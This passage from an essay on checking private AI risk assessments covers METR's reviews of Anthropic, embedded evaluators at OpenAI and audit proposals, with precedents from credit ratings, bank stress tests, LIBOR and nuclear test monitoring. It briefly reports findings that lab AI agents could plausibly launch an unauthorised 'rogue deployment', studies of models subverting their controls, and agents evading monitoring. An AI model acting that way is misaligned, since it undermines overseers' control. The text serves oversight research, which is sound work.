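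They suggest that evaluators publish a "Financial Incentive Statement" and separate the staff who make training data from the staff who grade, as financial firms separate departments with conflicting interests. A test owner would give up almost nothing by publishing the statement. If Epoch had been free to publish one in November 2024, it could have done so without revealing any FrontierMath problems.

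### What METR found by looking inside

A checker that doesn't sell tests avoids some of these conflicts. METR is the most active of these, and its 2026 work gives a fair idea of what outsiders gain when someone else reads the private material.

METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on whether AI could automate research. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but thought the report hadn't shown this. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too coarse to say much about risk, and Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. METR published both its original review and an updated one that took account of Anthropic's planned corrections.

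Readers can't detect a miscounted answer from a survey's public summary, so only an insider would find this kind of error. The error was minor, though, and METR helped more by separating a conclusion it accepted from an argument it didn't.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and private information about how the companies used and monitored them. METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could have started a small one but couldn't have made it highly robust against attempts to find it and shut it down.

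The companies had no right to approve the report, and METR described this as an improvement on earlier agreements. It also listed weaknesses in the arrangement. Any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its private information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company joined and left. Companies could redact or anonymise private details, and METR disclosed these changes only where it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. METR left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It explained that its work depends on good relations with them.

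METR stands by its conclusions, and they may well be sound despite all this. But a buyer choosing between two suppliers would want the comparison that METR avoided.

In August Anthropic published a new risk report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed that judgement for METR using the unredacted internal version of the report.

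Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models weren't capable enough to do much damage, rather than because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that their own methods would detect a higher risk. The examples that were left out of the public version had also lowered their opinion of Anthropic's monitoring.

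Two readers who see "METR agrees that risk is low" could therefore draw very different conclusions. Good safeguards might still work on next year's model, but an argument from limited capability weakens with each release. The reason for the verdict was at least as useful to the public as the verdict itself.

### A broad veto and a narrow one

Anthropic could have vetoed that October review or redacted any part of it. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues made only small changes in response to its comments. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact only private information, yet it redacted most of METR's best evidence. A contract's terms are therefore a poor guide to how much the public will learn. Anthropic had little reason to redact a short review of a document it had already published in part, and more reason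 to redact measurements of how quickly it was improving its models.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, roughly half a person-year, and held about 15 interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. METR also published a table of evidence it had seen but couldn't describe, including key intermediate measures and estimates of algorithmic progress.

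Two other facts disclosed in the assessment bear on how far to trust it. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving capabilities and safety. METR hadn't reached a conclusion, so Anthropic wasn't suppressing a finding, but a company that can drop a question midway has a lot of influence over the result. One METR team member had also discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

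*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives the best example of what the access achieved. Anthropic's public report in August said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said that a figure above 2 was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public sentence was true but gave the wrong impression, and only someone who had read both versions could have known. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought that they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

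Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them. Brinsa notes that METR recorded Anthropic's reason for the redactions without endorsing it.

Some of the stated uncertainty also dropped out as the result spread. The summary of the story from AP (2026) said that Anthropic was developing AI "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier, but left out the range of 1.3 to 3 and the restriction to well-specified tasks. Any headline omits such details, but if the method is public, a sceptical reader can reconstruct the range.

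### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that some safety evidence is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, so the company would let outsiders study it and publish their reasoned conclusions. It also said evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially. OpenAI announced its own programme a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

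| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Six METR staff, with less access for other evaluators | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Scope | Employee-like access, including internal tools | A scope agreed with each assessor |
| Control over publication | No veto over METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions | Assessors publish independently, but it can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
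| Money | No payment to METR for its autumn assessment, but free use of models | Has given METR access and model use |

Boero (2026) stressed in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic's lack of a veto is the biggest change from METR's earlier work there. Other evaluators at Anthropic have more limited rights to publish, so it matters which evaluator wrote a report.

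OpenAI's right to ask for a delay is reasonable if an assessor finds a security hole the company hasn't yet fixed. But if the finding is about a model's behaviour, a delay of a few months could mean OpenAI has already replaced the model by the time the public reads about it.

The bigger difference is scope. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, recalls that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged employee-level access in September. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot and the choice of assessors but says it doesn't meet that pledge. Researchers interviewed for NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also thought it fell well short. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a useful but limited six-week review of the company's alignment tests. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards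 Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for a team of six to spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their own controls during training, testing and internal use.

Less than three weeks later, Apollo and OpenAI were publicly disputing what they had agreed. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the assessment as covering only "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the limits on Apollo's access could leave it unable to tell whether the models would act against users or whether the safeguards would catch them if they did.

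Outsiders can't yet tell who is right about the agreement. But Apollo had insisted on the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency", and without that right outsiders might not have learned of any narrowing. The company can grant this right without revealing secrets, and knowing the limits changes how to read the final report. If Apollo finds no subversion in one part of one model's training, that is very little evidence about the rest.

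Some critics doubt that METR's access at Anthropic can work either. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR isn't independent, has too few staff, and has only the authority that Anthropic chooses to give it. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to give up the audit.

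The criticism about authority is hard to answer. Anthropic compared the arrangement to supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't ask its supervisor to leave. The criticism of METR's independence is weaker, because METR has published unwelcome findings about Anthropic, including the miscounted survey answer and the weak monitoring. But METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. This pressure probably affects which complaints METR chooses to make more than it affects the accuracy of its findings.

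### Audit levels, fees and accreditation

Both companies chose their evaluators and negotiated their own terms. Several proposals would replace this with something more standard.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels, based on how much an audit takes on trust. At the first, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company tells them. According to the paper, published in January 2026, this was the highest level that existing practice had achieved. At the second, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's statements, and examine the company as a whole. The paper recommends that the leading developers reach the second level soon. It describes the third and fourth levels as beyond current methods. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

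METR's autumn work at Anthropic had some features of the second level, such as staff interviews and data on the whole company's research. But METR relied on records and interviews without trying the unreleased models, and Anthropic could decline its requests, so the work couldn't have ruled out deception. Labeling the work with this limit would help readers who assume that an "independent assessment" is equivalent to a financial audit.

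Under the paper's proposals, conclusions would also lapse when the assumptions behind them stop holding. METR's October verdict is a good candidate for lapsing, since it concerned Anthropic's models as of July and rested largely on their limited ability. To protect their independence, auditors would disclose financial ties, work under standard terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving to a company they had audited. Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that would do the auditing, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have an interest in more audits, though tougher rules would bind them too.

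The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) focuses on who picks the auditor and who pays. It proposes that Congress create a clearinghouse to accredit auditing firms under direct government oversight. AI companies that opted in would pay fees to the clearinghouse, which would assign their auditors. Developers would still fund the system, but they couldn't reward an auditor for a favorable report, as issuers can under the issuer-pays model used for credit ratings.

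Joining a clearinghouse is voluntary, so a developer that expects a bad report can stay out unless customers or regulators insist on one. Neutral assignment of auditors also doesn't settle who may redact their findings. If a clearinghouse had sent a different team to Anthropic in August, the public might still have received the same redacted pages.

Bad rules could also make matters worse. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a poorly built scheme could miss the most important risks, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It gives the example of New York City's 2021 law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The Center's overview, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), adds that evaluations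 often fail to measure what their makers intend, and that there is little agreement on which risks matter most. Accrediting auditors would not fix a flawed test, but it would give the results official backing.

### What a checker can certify

Checkers are best at answering questions of fact. They can confirm that a public summary matches the private document, that a company ran the tests it described, or that a dangerous question in a private set is dangerous. For a commercial index, a mathematician with access to the private problems could confirm that the answer keys are right, and an accountant could confirm which developers pay the index's owner. Two competent checkers would nearly always agree on such questions, so it matters little who does the checking.

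Trusted insiders are a weaker substitute for publication when a finding depends on judgement. METR's estimate that AI caused about 80% of Anthropic's speed-up depends on how its staff weighed evidence with several plausible readings, and the METR team wasn't unanimous about the size of the speed-up. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that people can't develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgement. Companies don't yet make standard claims about loss of control that an auditor could verify, and researchers haven't settled how to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. AI evaluators often make up rules as they apply them, without the decades of debate behind the rules for auditing company accounts, and other people can't improve those rules unless they can see them.

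Cotra's argument is strong for methods and weaker for raw data. METR could use invented numbers to show how it would turn measures of algorithmic progress into an estimate, so that other researchers could criticise the method without seeing Anthropic's real numbers. Evaluators could also publish each team member's estimate separately. If five people who saw the same evidence gave figures between 1.3 and 3, the public would learn how much the estimate depended on who made it, without competitors learning anything about Anthropic's training.

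A second evaluator with the same access would be better still. If METR and another group separately read the withheld examples and both thought the monitoring was weak, readers would have more reason to believe them. Companies already give several groups access, but mostly to work on different questions. This covers more ground, but each conclusion then depends on one team.

### What an outsider can do about a wrong score

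A developer that thinks a private test has marked its model's correct answer wrong can only ask the owner to check, and it may not know which question to dispute. If the test were public, the developer could point to the question, much as Liu could use HAL's public logs to show that HAL's grading was at fault. OpenAI's access to FrontierMath made its score look suspect, but it also gave OpenAI a better chance than its rivals of spotting a faulty answer.

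A private test's owner could offer every developer the same limited appeal. The developer would get a list of the questions its model failed, by number only, and could nominate some of them for review without seeing them. An outside expert would check those questions and an equal number picked at random. The owner would publish how many in each group were faulty and rescore every model. The share of faulty questions in the random group would give everyone an estimate of the error rate for the whole test. Limiting each developer to one appeal per release would stop it from learning too much from the results.

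A buyer or a member of the public has even fewer options. The dispute procedures in OpenAI's protocols cover the company and its assessors, not customers, and the state laws on redaction don't give customers a right to see the unredacted text. An outsider therefore depends on the evaluator noticing an error, choosing to raise it, and having the right to publish it. METR could do all three when it found the miscounted survey answer. Evaluators and companies could make that routine by publishing a dated list of the errors the evaluator reported and what the company did about each, with the confidential ones reduced to a single line.

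## What credit ratings, bank stress tests and financial benchmarks show

Investors and regulators relied on judgements they couldn't fully check long before anyone tracked AI. Four cases from finance are useful precedents because a different part of the method was secret in each. Each method failed or drew years of complaints before regulators changed the rules, though two of the reforms are too recent to judge.

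### Credit ratings and the AAA threshold

Credit rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, with AAA as the best grade. Since the 1970s the big agencies have mostly used the issuer-pays model, in which the company selling the bond pays for its rating. Investors get the rating free, but the agency has a reason to please the seller.

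The worst failures before 2008 involved collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs. A bank pools many loans or bonds and sells claims on the pool in slices called tranches. The bottom tranche takes the first losses, and the top one loses money only after every tranche below it is wiped out, so a pool of risky loans can produce AAA securities.

The estimated risk of the top tranche depends on whether loans are assumed to default together. Suppose a pool has 100 equal loans, each with a 10% chance of paying back nothing, and the top tranche loses money if more than 30 default. If the defaults are independent, the top tranche has less than a one in 100 million chance of losing money. Now suppose instead that there is a 90% chance of a healthy economy, in which 6% of loans default, and a 10% chance of a recession, in which 46% default. The average default rate is still 10%, but the top tranche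 loses money about one time in ten.

S&P distributed the software it used to rate CDOs, so issuers could adjust the pool of assets and the sizes of the tranches until the top tranche just qualified for AAA. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009), in *The Alchemy of CDO Credit Ratings*, examined 3,912 tranches backed by corporate loans and found the deals strikingly uniform. Most of the securities were rated AAA, while the average loan behind them was rated B+, well below investment grade. Because so many deals followed the same template, any mistake in the model affected all of them.

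Issuers also had a reason to buy the riskiest bonds within each grade, since the model treated bonds with the same rating alike. Mortgage-related bonds that ended up inside CDOs later suffered downgrades at least twice as severe as those of bonds with the same rating outside CDOs.

Investors couldn't see how far the agencies departed from their own models. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) compared the model's results with the final ratings for 916 CDOs from one leading agency. The agency often allowed a larger AAA tranche than its model supported. It might, for example, accept $75 million of AAA securities in a $100 million deal when the model supported only $65 million. The usual factors didn't explain these adjustments. The deals with the worst model results got the largest adjustments, and deals with larger adjustments later suffered worse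 downgrades. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's default standard for AA.

The agency's staff also disagreed on the assumptions. If the staff who issued new ratings had followed the procedures of those who monitored existing ones, 19.7% of CDOs would have had at least one AAA tranche that failed a key criterion.

According to Benmelech and Dlugosz's *The Credit Rating Crisis*, rating agencies made more than 2,000 downgrades in November 2007 alone, and over 11,000 of the downgrades during the crisis affected AAA securities. About 500 tranches fell by more than ten notches, enough to take a bond from AAA to junk.

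Benmelech and Dlugosz also found signs of "rating shopping", in which an issuer approaches several agencies and uses the most generous. NBER's *The Credit Rating Crisis* gives an example from December 2005, when S&P changed its criteria and put tranches from 18 deals on watch for a downgrade. Fourteen of the 18 deals had ratings from S&P alone. But more than 80% of all tranches had ratings from two or three agencies, so shopping can't have caused most of the damage. The agencies made similar mistakes, so a second rating was of little use.

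### What the Dodd-Frank rules changed

In 2009 the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), told credit rating agencies to record the reason for any material gap between a model's result and the final rating of a structured product, such as a collateralized debt obligation (CDO). SEC examiners can read those records, but the public can't. Under the SEC's 2014 rules, which implement the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, agencies publish a form with each rating that gives the version of the method, the main assumptions and the limits of the data. They also publish statistics on how their past ratings performed.

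Congress kept the issuer-pays model. The Senate had voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to structured deals, but the final law only ordered a study, and the SEC never adopted the idea. The Federation of American Scientists' proposed clearinghouse for AI auditors closely resembles that board, so it will probably meet similar resistance.

*Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) found that after the Act, agencies gave corporate bonds lower ratings and issued more false warnings, and investors reacted less to downgrades. The agencies seem to have become more cautious without becoming more accurate. The Act also raised their legal liability, which could explain the caution better than the disclosure rules do.

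### Why the Federal Reserve kept its models secret

The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, regularly tests whether the largest banks could survive a severe recession. *Next Steps in the Evolution of Stress Testing* (Tarullo, 2016), a speech by a Fed governor, describes the procedure. Banks send the Fed detailed data on their loans and trading positions. The Fed writes a hypothetical scenario, uses its own models to project each bank's losses over nine quarters, and publishes the results.

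Since 2020, stress test results have helped set how much capital (roughly, shareholders' money available to absorb losses) a bank must hold. In Tarullo's example, the stress scenario cuts a bank's capital from 13% to 8% of its risk-weighted assets, so the bank needs a stress buffer of 5%. Adding the basic minimum of 4.5% and a 3% surcharge for the most important banks brings the total to 12.5%. If the bank's capital falls below that level, the Fed restricts what it can pay its shareholders.

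The Fed published its scenarios and results but not the equations in its models. From 2019 it listed the key variables and showed how the models treated some hypothetical loan portfolios. Tarullo worried that if the Fed disclosed more, banks would "take risks in areas not well-captured by the stress test".

*Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2020) formally models this worry. In the model, a bank knows what a risky asset would be worth in a crisis, while the regulator has only a noisy estimate. The bank wants the asset whatever that value is, but society benefits only if the asset would hold enough of its value.

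Suppose society is better off if the asset would be worth at least 50 cents on the dollar. The regulator's estimate can be off by up to 20 cents in either direction, and every error in that range is equally likely. The bank gains 70 cents per dollar invested if it passes the test and loses $2.50 if it fails.

If the regulator reveals its estimate, a bank considering an asset worth 40 cents will buy it whenever the estimate is above 50 cents, which happens a quarter of the time, because the bank is then certain to pass the test. If the regulator keeps the estimate secret, the bank has a 75% chance of failing and does not buy it.

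Secrecy can also lead the bank to pass up a good investment. An asset worth 60 cents has a 25% chance of failing the stress test, so the bank expects to gain about 53 cents and lose about 63, and it doesn't buy. The regulator can prevent this by lowering the pass mark to 45. The chance of failing then drops to 12.5%, so the bank buys the good asset and still avoids the bad one. Leitner and Williams prove that a regulator that can set the pass mark freely always does better by hiding its model than by revealing it fully.

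The result changes when banks differ but all face the same pass mark. The table adds a second bank that loses only 10 cents per dollar if it fails.

| Pass mark | Bank that loses $2.50 by failing | Bank that loses 10 cents by failing |
|---|---|---|
| 45 cents | Buys only the good asset | Buys both |
| 50 cents | Buys neither | Buys both |
| 56 cents | Buys neither | Buys only the good asset |

No pass mark makes both banks choose well, and Leitner and Williams show that revealing the model can then be the better policy. The published version, *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2023), adds that partial disclosure can be best even with an ideal pass mark, for example if banks have a high appetite for risk. One danger of partial disclosure is that too many banks may copy the made-up portfolios that the Fed uses as illustrations, since those are the ones with predictable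 results.

The formal model takes the regulator's estimate as given, but secrecy also makes it harder to judge how good that estimate is. In *A regulatory stress test to-do list*, Kupiec objects that confidential models can't be independently checked, and uses data from the 2008 crisis to argue that inaccurate models could misdirect a great deal of bank lending.

### The Fed changes course

Banks had complained about the Fed's stress tests for years, and in December 2024 their trade groups sued. The Fed had already announced that month that it would open its models and scenarios to public comment. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, said it was disappointing that it took a lawsuit to get the board to act. According to ABA Banking Journal (2025), she also complained that the tests had always been too opaque, that results varied too much from year to year, and that banks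 had no real way to appeal.

The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) gave the equations, variables and coefficients of the 21 component models, along with their known limitations and the alternatives staff had considered. The Fed expected academics and analysts to suggest improvements, banks to plan better, and investors to get a clearer view of each bank's risks.

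Michael Barr, a Fed governor, voted against disclosing the Fed's stress test models. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) predicted that banks would move into assets whose risks the models understate, and so end up holding the same assets. He also expected capital requirements to only ratchet down, since banks will object to every assumption that raises them but not to those that are too lenient. If disclosure turns out to be a mistake, the Fed can't reverse it.

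Barr had some numbers to support the ratchet argument. The Fed revised several models as it published them, and the new credit, market and operational risk models would have raised projected capital in the 2024 or 2025 test by about one percentage point, or $115 billion. The Fed expected a revised revenue model to offset most of this, but Barr doubted the offset would last because that model would use the banks' own estimates of some income and costs.

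The 2026 test mostly used the 2025 models while the Fed reviewed the comments. In February the Federal Reserve (2026) also froze each bank's stress buffer until 2027. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, Barr (2026) called this the stagnation he had predicted, since the buffers no longer reflected the banks' current risks.

On 30 September 2026 the Fed's board adopted the stress test changes by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The Fed will now take comments every year on its scenarios and on major changes to its models, and will average each bank's results over two years. According to 鲍, in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, the averaging starts in 2028 and the Fed expects it to halve the yearly swings in requirements. Each year the average changes by half the difference between the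 newest result and the one from two years earlier. The drawback is that a bank that suddenly becomes riskier faces only half the increase in the first year.

Nobody knows yet whether the reform works, because banks have had little time to respond to the published models. Researchers could watch for banks gradually shifting into assets that get favorable results in the models, since that would be the easiest sign of gaming to spot.

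Barr had instead suggested that test results stop setting capital levels directly, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed’s Barr Offers Alternative Reforms to Big-Bank Stress Test* (2025). Banks would then have much less reason to complain about a secret model and less reason to game a public one.

### A published test that failed

The US had already tried tying capital requirements to a public stress test. OFHEO, which regulated Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two large companies that buy and guarantee American mortgages, published its model in full. *Supervisory Stress Tests, Model Risk, and Model Disclosure* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2013) describes how this "fully disclosed" test failed. The companies kept passing it, and in September 2008 the government had to take both of them over.

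Frame, Gerardi and Willen, in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, studied how the test treated 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, the most common kind, and found two faults that each led it to greatly underestimate losses. OFHEO never updated the model or its parameters while the rule was in force, so the model did not reflect how mortgages had changed during the boom. The house price fall in the test's scenario was also too mild.

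Neither fault depends on the companies gaming the test, so this case supports Barr's warning about stagnation more than his warning about gaming. It is only one case, though, and the Fed has promised to revisit its models every year. The failure is also a reason to expect less from publishing everything. Anyone could have rerun OFHEO's test with a larger fall in house prices, but that would have helped only if OFHEO had then acted on the result.

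### ESG ratings disagree about what they measure

ESG ratings grade companies on their environmental, social and governance record. The raters sell their data to investors and have traditionally shared much of the detail behind their scores only with paying customers. Unlike credit ratings, which can be checked against defaults, ESG ratings have no agreed outcome that would show which rater was right.

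*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six major ESG raters and found that the correlations between pairs of them ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, averaging 0.54. An earlier version of the paper put the correlation between Moody's and S&P's credit ratings at 0.99. If scores follow a bell curve, the average ESG correlation means that a company in the top half of one rater's list has about a 68% chance of being in the top half of another's, compared with 50% if the ratings were unrelated. For the two credit ratings, the chance is about 95%.

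The researchers sorted the raters' indicators into common categories and found that only 6% of the disagreement came from how raters weighted topics, 38% from which topics they covered, and 56% from how they measured the same topic. For example, one rater might judge a company's treatment of workers by staff turnover, another by the number of lawsuits. They also found that a rater who liked a company overall tended to score it well on individual topics, so the topic scores are less independent than they look.

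The European Union's rules on ESG ratings took effect in July 2026. Raters need authorisation from the EU's markets regulator and must publish the outlines of their methods. If they combine environmental, social and governance ratings into one score, they must give the weights. They must also say whether a rating covers the risks to the company or the company's effect on the world. The rules don't make raters use the same method, and a public outline may not show that one rater counts lawsuits and another staff turnover. More disclosure should help investors understand why raters disagree, but it is unlikely to reduce the disagreement much.

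Agreement isn't proof of accuracy either. Most of the failed CDO tranches had ratings from at least two agencies.

### LIBOR had a public formula and private inputs

LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was for decades the reference interest rate for loans and derivatives worth hundreds of trillions of dollars. Its method was almost completely public. Every working day, each bank on a panel stated the rate at which it thought it could borrow from other banks. The administrator dropped the highest and lowest quarters of the answers, averaged the rest, and published the average with each bank's answer, but only the banks knew their actual borrowing costs.

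Dropping the highest and lowest submissions is a weak defence against a dishonest bank. Suppose 16 banks submit rates of 4.01%, 4.02% and so on up to 4.16%. The middle eight average 4.085%. If the bank at 4.16% submits 4.00% instead, the average falls to 4.075%, even though the formula discards that bank's submission both times. A trader who profits from a lower rate, with contracts covering three months' interest on $10 billion, would gain $250,000 from that fall of a hundredth of a percentage point.

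Traders at several banks asked the colleagues who made the submissions for this sort of help. Barclays paid about $450 million in 2012 to settle with regulators, and fines across the industry reached about $9 billion. During the financial crisis, some banks also submitted rates that were too low, because submissions were published and accurate ones would have shown that other banks were nervous about lending to them. One of the first reforms therefore made LIBOR less open by delaying the publication of individual submissions for three months.

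The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the global association of market regulators, published 19 principles for financial benchmarks in 2013. Under the principles, benchmark administrators should rely on real transactions where they can and rank other data below them. They should publish their method, consult users before changing it, and briefly explain how much judgement went into each result. They should also have a complaints procedure, submit to audits and keep records for five years.

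The principles improved LIBOR's management, but banks had largely stopped making the kind of loans it was meant to measure. One panel submitted daily rates for a type of loan that had only 15 suitable transactions in all of 2016. Regulators ended most versions of LIBOR after 2021, and the dollar panel closed in June 2023. The main dollar replacement is based on the actual prices of overnight loans backed by US government bonds, a market too big for one bank to manipulate easily.

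### What carries over to AI, and what doesn't

Some AI indices share LIBOR's weakness because they include scores that developers report for their own models. An index could rank its data as IOSCO suggests, with independent runs first and developers' own figures last, and publish the share of each score that comes from each source. Artificial Analysis already follows part of IOSCO's advice on methodology by keeping a dated log of changes. A formal complaints procedure would take little effort to add.

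The credit rating case suggests publishing a model's answer next to the final judgement. Griffin and Tang could find the adjustments only because they had both the model's answers and the final ratings. If a test score crosses an AI developer's threshold but the developer decides the risk is low, it could state what the score alone would have implied and why the developer disagreed, which would not help an attacker.

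When a party runs its own test, meeting a public threshold is also easier than being as safe as the threshold implies. A CDO issuer could rearrange the pool until it qualified for the rating. An AI developer can run a dangerous-capability test with fewer attempts or weaker tools until the score falls below the threshold. Rules on how hard testers must try to bring out the capability would help more than hiding the threshold, since the developer usually set it.

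The Fed's reform is only a partial precedent for full publication, because the Fed is publishing its formulas while the loan data that banks submit stay confidential. Outsiders still can't recompute a bank's result, much as they couldn't recompute an AI index with a public formula and private questions. Leaks also do more harm in AI, because a developer that has the answers can train on them, whereas a bank that knows the coefficients still has to buy different assets to exploit them. The Fed can also order every large bank to hand over its data, while most AI evaluators need an invitation from the developer.

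The biggest difference is whether later events reveal a rating's mistakes. If an agency gives each of 1,000 bonds a 1% chance of default and the true figure is 3%, about 30 will default instead of 10, and everyone can see the mistake. Much the same is true of an AI capability index, because customers soon find out whether a highly rated model can do the work.

Outcomes provide almost no test of ratings of catastrophic AI risk. Suppose five developers each report a yearly risk of 0.1%. If they are right, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 95%. If the true risk is ten times higher, the chance is still 61%. Ten years without a catastrophe would do little to separate a good rating from a very bad one, and the event that would settle the question is the catastrophe the rating is meant to prevent. CDO ratings had a milder version of this problem, since they seemed accurate until house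 prices fell across the whole country at once.

Raters could partly make up for this by forecasting more common events. A group that calls a developer's risk low could predict how many times the developer's AI agents will evade the company's monitoring in the next year, then publish the actual count. The developer would have to report those incidents honestly, and nobody knows how closely the number of incidents tracks the risk of a catastrophe. But a rater whose forecasts of small failures were repeatedly wrong would struggle to defend its opinion about large ones.

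## What intelligence estimates and arms control show

People who rate catastrophic AI risk use evidence they can't publish to judge dangers that may never happen. Intelligence agencies have worked under the same conditions for decades. Governments made some badly wrong claims based on the agencies' work, and we can now trace where the mistakes arose and who found them.

### Measuring Soviet nuclear tests from abroad

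In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Both governments said they were observing the limit from 1976, though the US Senate didn't approve the treaty until 1990. Meanwhile, American officials judged the size of Soviet tests mainly from seismic waves recorded outside the Soviet Union.

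Seismologists average the readings from many stations into a magnitude, a logarithmic measure like those used for earthquakes. They then use a formula to convert the magnitude into a yield, the energy of the explosion. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, gave the formula's general form in 1988 as M = A + B log Y + bias correction, where M is the magnitude and Y is the yield. The government kept the values it used for A and B secret.

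It had derived them mostly from American tests in Nevada and French ones in the Sahara, because it didn't know the yields of most Soviet tests. But the rock deep under Nevada is hot and absorbs much of the energy in P waves, the fast waves that travel through the body of the Earth, while the cold rock under the main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, transmits them well. The same explosion therefore looks bigger in Kazakhstan, and the bias correction must remove this difference.

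*Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) includes enough numbers to show how much yield estimates depend on that correction. Its formula for large Nevada explosions is log₁₀(yield) = 1.25 × magnitude − 4.95. The largest Soviet tests after the treaty reached a magnitude of about 6.2, which gives 1.25 × 6.2 − 4.95 = 2.8, or about 630 kilotons. Subtracting a correction from the magnitude first gives a much lower yield.

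| Correction | Corrected magnitude | Estimated yield |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 630 kilotons |
| 0.2 (official figure from 1977) | 6.0 | 355 kilotons |
| 0.35 | 5.85 | 230 kilotons |
| 0.45 (Evernden and Marsh's estimate for Kazakhstan) | 5.75 | 173 kilotons |

Each extra tenth of a magnitude unit in the correction cuts the estimated yield by a quarter, so the choice of correction largely decided whether the Soviet Union appeared to be cheating.

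Evernden and Marsh could estimate the correction without secret data by using Rayleigh waves. These waves travel along the surface and mostly avoid the hot rock, so their size depends much less on the test site. For 33 Soviet tests, the P-wave formula gave yields three to four times higher than the Rayleigh waves did. Removing a threefold difference takes a correction of 0.38, and removing a fourfold difference takes 0.48. An earlier warning came in 1965, when the Nevada formula put an 80-kiloton U.S. explosion on an Alaskan island at 300 kilotons.

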